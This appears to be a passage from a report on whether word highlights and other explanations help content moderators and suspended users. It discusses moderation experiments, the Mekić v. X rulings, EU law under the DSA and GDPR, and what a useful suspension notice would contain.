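| Nguyen and colleagues | Online workers | Highlights | 50% | No reported gain over no help | No reported saving |
| *BiasX* | Online workers | Reasons written by researchers | 100% | 4.7 points higher | 4 to 5 seconds more |

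Highlights tend to make moderators faster, if they help at all, while good written explanations improved accuracy but took longer to use. This is probably because a highlight adds no facts to the post. It may help a moderator find an insult, but finding it is often easy. Carton and colleagues think the difficulty in their task was judging how other people would take the words.

Professionals and online workers each saved time with highlights in at least one experiment, and neither group became more accurate, so the difference between them explains less of the results than it might seem to. Professional experience probably matters more for other kinds of help. For example, the text of a rule did not make Snapchat's moderators faster, but it could be useful to a beginner. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) found that users, AI systems and professional moderators apply different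 thresholds, especially for hate speech, which is another reason not to assume that online workers' results carry over to professionals.

Calabrese and colleagues never showed moderators the same highlighted spans without the labels that tied them to a rule, so the highlighting alone might have produced the whole time saving. This is quite possible, because unlabelled highlights also saved time in Carton's experiment. Adding a block of 800 posts with unlabelled spans would have settled the question.

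How often the classifier's advice was right may matter more than any of this. If highlights make people trust a classifier, their accuracy should fall when it is right 38% of the time and rise when it is right 90% of the time. A real queue may not match either figure. Many platforms send people the cases near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, so its advice there is probably less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. A platform should therefore test highlights on posts from its own queue.

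### Recent studies and image moderators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiments of Carton or Calabrese. Some recent studies ask people to rate explanations instead of measuring their decisions. For example, three students gave Hee and Lee's meme interpretations an average of 3.15 out of 5 for helpfulness. Every meme was hateful, so the ratings can't show whether the interpretations helped anyone tell hateful memes from harmless ones.

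*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) reports a trial of language models in a live review queue, a setting closer to real work. Precision and recall (the share of violations found) rose by 9 to 11 points, and the use of reviewers' time improved by 41.5%. The paper proposes several ways to help reviewers, including filtering out harmless posts, detecting reviewers' likely errors and showing them useful context. The main figures don't separate the effect of explanations from that of the other kinds of help.

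No published experiment appears to have tested how saliency heat maps affect image moderators' decisions either. Research on image moderation has concentrated on showing moderators less of each image. In *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018) designed experiments with blurred images to find out how little a reviewer can see and still identify a violation. Park and colleagues cite later work in which blurring and removing colour made people feel better without reducing their accuracy. However, *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) warns that blurring often hides details a moderator needs.

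A heat map would do nearly the opposite, by drawing a moderator's eye to what may be the most disturbing part of the picture. It might save her a second or two, as marked words do, but it could also make the work more distressing. Software could instead use the attributions to choose which regions to blur, and let her reveal them one at a time. If the attributions missed a disturbing region, she would see it unblurred, and if they marked a harmless one, she would spend a little time uncovering it.

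## Justifying a decision to the owner of a flagged account

The owner of a suspended account wants to know whether the platform was entitled to suspend it. To answer her, the platform has to name the rule it applied and the facts that put her in breach of it, such as a post, its date and any earlier strikes. A highlight can at best show some of the reasons a classifier gave her post a high score, which are different from the grounds for suspending her account.

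### A word that explained a restriction without justifying it

On October 11, 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, posted on X about a news report that covered criticism of an EU proposal to combat child sexual abuse. He warned that the chats of hundreds of millions of people would soon be scanned. X's automated system linked the post to child sexual exploitation and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting his name to people who wanted to mention him, left his posts out of search results, and hid them from the timelines of people who didn't follow him (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). X later reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule, and lifted the restriction.

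The post contained the Dutch word "kinderporno" (child pornography), according to *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion for a later stage of the dispute. If the post had scored 0.80 and masking this word would have lowered the score to 0.10 (both numbers are invented), highlighting it would be faithful and would explain the restriction very well. The highlight would not justify the restriction, because discussing a law against child abuse material doesn't break X's rules.

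The highlight would still have helped Mekić, who could have replied that the word came from a news headline. But a less confident user might have concluded that X bans the word and avoided the subject from then on.

Conversely, if a classifier flags a real death threat only because of the writer's dialect, the platform is right to remove the post, even though the classifier has a serious fault. The fault matters a great deal to an auditor, but it gives the person who made the threat no good argument for restoring the post.

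Marked words can justify a decision if someone chose them for that purpose. For example, the labelled spans that Snapchat's moderators saw identified a group and the dehumanising comparison made about it, which was the content that broke the rule. Users can't tell such spans from a saliency highlight, so a platform that shows them coloured words should explain what the colour means.

### What EU law requires

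The DSA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, give users several relevant rights.

| Provision | When it applies | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | It removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because of what the user posted | Give the restriction and its duration, the facts, the rule or law and why the content breaks it, any use of automation, and the ways to appeal |
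| DSA, Article 20 | A user complains about such a decision | Run a free complaints system for at least six months after the decision, and not decide complaints by automated means alone |
| DSA, Article 23 | A user frequently posts manifestly illegal content | Warn her first, suspend her for a reasonable period, and consider the number and share of illegal posts, their gravity and her intentions |
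| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her | Give meaningful information about the logic involved and, in most cases, let her contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene |

None of these provisions requires a highlight. Article 17 requires the platform to say whether it used automation, but not which words raised the score. The statement must also be specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. If a platform removes a 40-minute video for hate speech, it should probably say which part was hateful, but a timestamp or a quotation would be enough.

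Article 17 may also have a gap. It covers restrictions imposed because of "information provided by the recipient", meaning the user. A platform that bans an account for suspicious behaviour, without pointing to any content, could argue that it owes no statement of reasons.

Article 23 requires the platform to consider what share of the account's posts are illegal as well as how many, and highlights on the illegal posts can't show that share. However, the article covers only manifestly illegal content, so it doesn't limit suspensions for breaking a platform's own rules.

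The main ruling on explanations under the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit assessment company told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight, and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

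The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. They added that a national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A platform that explained a decision with a convincing but unfaithful highlight would arguably violate that requirement.

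The suggestion about different data also fits occlusion better than Shapley values, because only occlusion shows the user what the score would have been without a particular word. The GDPR's introductory text mentions visualisation "where appropriate", so a platform may use a heat map if it helps but doesn't have to.

### What Dutch courts have decided

Mekić discovered the restriction only because other users noticed it. X told the Amsterdam court that it had sent him three messages about it. The first was an automatic reply saying that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". The second, a month later, described X's automated checks in general terms, and X could not prove that he had received it. The third, in January 2024, identified the post but did not state the extent of the restriction or any way to appeal.

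The court found that none of the three satisfied Article 17. X argued that it had restricted an account rather than any specific content, but the court replied that hiding an account also hides its posts. X also argued that sending such notices would be disproportionate, but the court answered that large platforms have greater obligations under the law.

Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes this as the first ruling he knew of on Article 17 and shadow banning (restricting users without telling them). It was also the first he knew of to award damages under the DSA. Mekić had claimed $1.87 for the days he had paid for a service he didn't fully receive.

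X could have prevented much of this dispute with a two-sentence notice. If it had told Mekić on the first day that its software had linked this post to child sexual exploitation, and explained how to appeal, he could have pointed out the mistake at once.

His second case concerned access to his data. The day before the Article 17 ruling, the Amsterdam court ordered X to answer his GDPR requests or pay €4,000 a day, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. X then released notes about his account from Guano, its internal moderation system, but blacked out large parts. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled mostly in his favour in April 2026, two and a half years after the restriction. According to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026), he had received only about 10% of his data until then.

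The same appeal court had already ruled in April 2023 on cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola (Metikoš, 2023). Uber had deactivated some of the drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and the court decided that Uber's staff had played too small a part for these to count as human decisions. A platform therefore can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions simply by having someone click "confirm".

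### What users received in 2026

Meta was right to ban the account in the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, had twice shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta had restricted it ten times in the previous year, but reviewed these threats only after the journalist complained through people she knew at the company. A saliency highlight would have exposed nothing in this case, because Meta's mistake was leaving the threats up and its staff made the final decision.

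The Oversight Board also received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content when they had posted nothing like it. Others said they had received no explanation, or that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't show how often such mistakes happen.

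When Meta removes a post, it tells the user what kind of violation it found and links to the relevant policy. This can still leave the user with very little to contest. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

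If a classifier had reacted to a phrase in her posts, such as "learn English fast", a highlight might have exposed that error, because she could have shown that the phrase was ordinary advertising. If an account-level model had reacted to her followers' behaviour, there would have been no phrase to highlight. In either case, simply naming the supposedly fraudulent posts or behaviour would have given her something to answer.

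Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. If the hackers also posted the material, the classifier would have been right to flag it, and a highlight on it would have been faithful. The mistake would have been attributing the material to Rodney, which a record of logins could have shown.

Meta told the *New York Times*, which reported these cases, that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta also said that its newer tools catch 10% more violations than human staff. But better tools don't help a user who is banned by mistake and can't find out why.

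Discord's mistaken bans had a different kind of cause. Washenko (2026), in *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, reports that the bug may have led to around 8,200 of them. Whether highlights would have exposed such a bug depends on where it occurs:

- If the software sends the classifier the wrong message, a highlight could mark words that the user never wrote, and she would notice immediately.
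- If the classifier correctly gives a message a score of 0.10 and faulty code bans the account anyway, the highlight would look normal. The score and the threshold would reveal the error.
- If the software applies one person's violation to another person's account, the highlight could be faithful and even mark a real violation. The username and the link to the message would reveal the error.

### Whether marked words would help with an appeal

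The experiments with moderators offer only indirect evidence about account owners. Highlights didn't help online workers correct a classifier's mistakes, but those workers were judging strangers' comments. An account owner knows what she meant and who her audience was, and she has a strong reason to look for a mistake, so the same highlights might help her more.

Perceived fairness is a risky measure of success for highlights, though a platform might be more interested in it. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake. With a plain notice, 40 of the 100 wronged users appeal, as do 90 of the other 900. The platform then adds highlights that look convincing, and both numbers halve. Users rate the decisions as fairer and the platform saves money on appeals, but 20 more people accept a mistake they would otherwise have challenged.

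A useful experiment would therefore separate correct removals from mistaken ones. It could randomly give users one of three notices:

1. The post and the rule.
2. The same notice, with the passage that broke the rule marked.
3. The same notice as the first, with a saliency highlight.

The best notice would get the most mistaken removals overturned on appeal without greatly increasing the number of hopeless appeals. The second notice could well do better than the third, because it identifies the claim the user has to answer.

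### The platforms' case for saying less

X argued that bad actors could compare its internal notes with their own posts to work out which keywords it looks for. Irion and colleagues reply that the notes record the results of moderation, not the logic behind it. They say anyone could guess that X watches for "kinderporno", and that modern systems are too complex and change too often to be easily reconstructed. Users can also learn a lot without the notes, such as by checking whether their posts still appear in searches.

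These are good arguments for releasing the notes, but they are weaker for highlights. Irion and colleagues accept that the risk generally grows with the amount of detail disclosed about how a decision was made. A spammer who sees only decisions has to test a post word by word to find what triggers a removal. A faithful highlight could show him the word after a single post, and he could then respell it on all his other accounts. Telling him which post broke which rule reveals much less.

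The risk is also concentrated in enforcement against platform manipulation and spam, which accounted for 97% of the roughly 4.53 million measures X took in the Netherlands under its own terms from October 2024 to March 2025. Article 17 exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms don't have to explain their decisions to most commercial spammers. As a result, the users who most need an explanation, those a classifier has mistaken for spammers, may not get one either.

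**Privacy.** The evidence against an account can include other people's data. If the owner of the banned Instagram account had learned who reported him, the journalist could have been in greater danger. Article 17 requires a platform to identify the person who reported the content only where strictly necessary. A platform can usually protect other people by leaving out their names, for example by saying that 40 banned accounts had used the same device as the user's account.

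In the phone contract case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A company that wants to protect such information must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the user may see.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this with X's notes. It read them without the redactions and assessed each kind of information separately, as ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes:

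| Information | Could X withhold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not safe for work" | No | X described only a general risk of evasion |
| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability, not how the system works |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were few of them, and some were out of date |
| Account security data | No | Mekić already knew most of it |
| Technical data | No | X gave no concrete reason for secrecy |
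| Employees' names | Yes | They are other people's data, and Mekić didn't want them |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, if it gave the day | The system's reaction speed could help people who run bots |

van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, gives the Dutch government's view that the ruling applies existing law to one specific case. She adds that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances.

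The ruling doesn't settle whether a user can demand a highlight. Irion and colleagues argue that a platform's assessments of a user's posts count as her personal data. On that view, if a platform had already computed and stored a highlight for her post, she could plausibly ask for a copy. If it had never computed one, she would have to rely on her right to an explanation.

### What a useful notice would contain

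The following notice is for an imaginary user whom a platform has suspended for a week.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Restriction | You cannot post or comment from October 3 to October 10, in any country. |
| Rule | Hate speech: do not compare people to animals because of their immigration status. |
| Content | Your comment of October 2, shown here in full with the post you were replying to. |
| Reason | The comment calls immigrants vermin. We allow people to quote such language to condemn it, but found no sign that you were doing so. |
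| History | This is your third strike in a year. The others were on March 4 and June 20. Without any one of the three, we would not have suspended you. |
| Who decided | A classifier flagged the comment, and a reviewer confirmed the violation. |
| Appeal | You can appeal until April 3. Tell us if you were quoting someone, reporting news or joking, or if someone else used your account. A person will read your answer. |

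Article 17 already requires most of this. The main additions are the strike history, the exception the reviewer considered, and the suggested grounds for appeal. The Oversight Board recommends access to past violations, and suggests that platforms explore tags such as "it's news reporting", which would have suited Mekić's post. It also wants users to be able to read the reasons and appeal after a permanent ban, since they can't read a notice inside an account they are locked out of.

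The example contains no score or highlight, and this user doesn't need either. In a long post, the platform could mark the passage that breaks the rule. If it also wants to show what influenced the classifier, it should first test the explanation method on that classifier, then add a plain label, such as "These words raised the automated score. Using them is not always against our rules." The label matters most when software made the decision alone. If a reviewer decided independently, the highlight explains only why the comment reached them.

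Some notices need different evidence because a platform can't send child abuse images back to a user. It can instead give the date of the upload and the device used. Someone whose account had been hacked could recognise from these details that she hadn't uploaded the images.

Decisions are harder to justify when an account-level model flagged the account. A user who is told "Our model gave your account a score of 0.93" doesn't learn which rule the account broke or how. If she is told "Your account sent 4,000 friend requests in two days, and our limit is 500", she can check the claim or explain that someone had stolen her password. The platform's staff would have to find such a fact behind the score. If they can't, the platform has grounds for suspicion but no reason it can give her, and it would do better to ask her to verify her identity than to suspend her.
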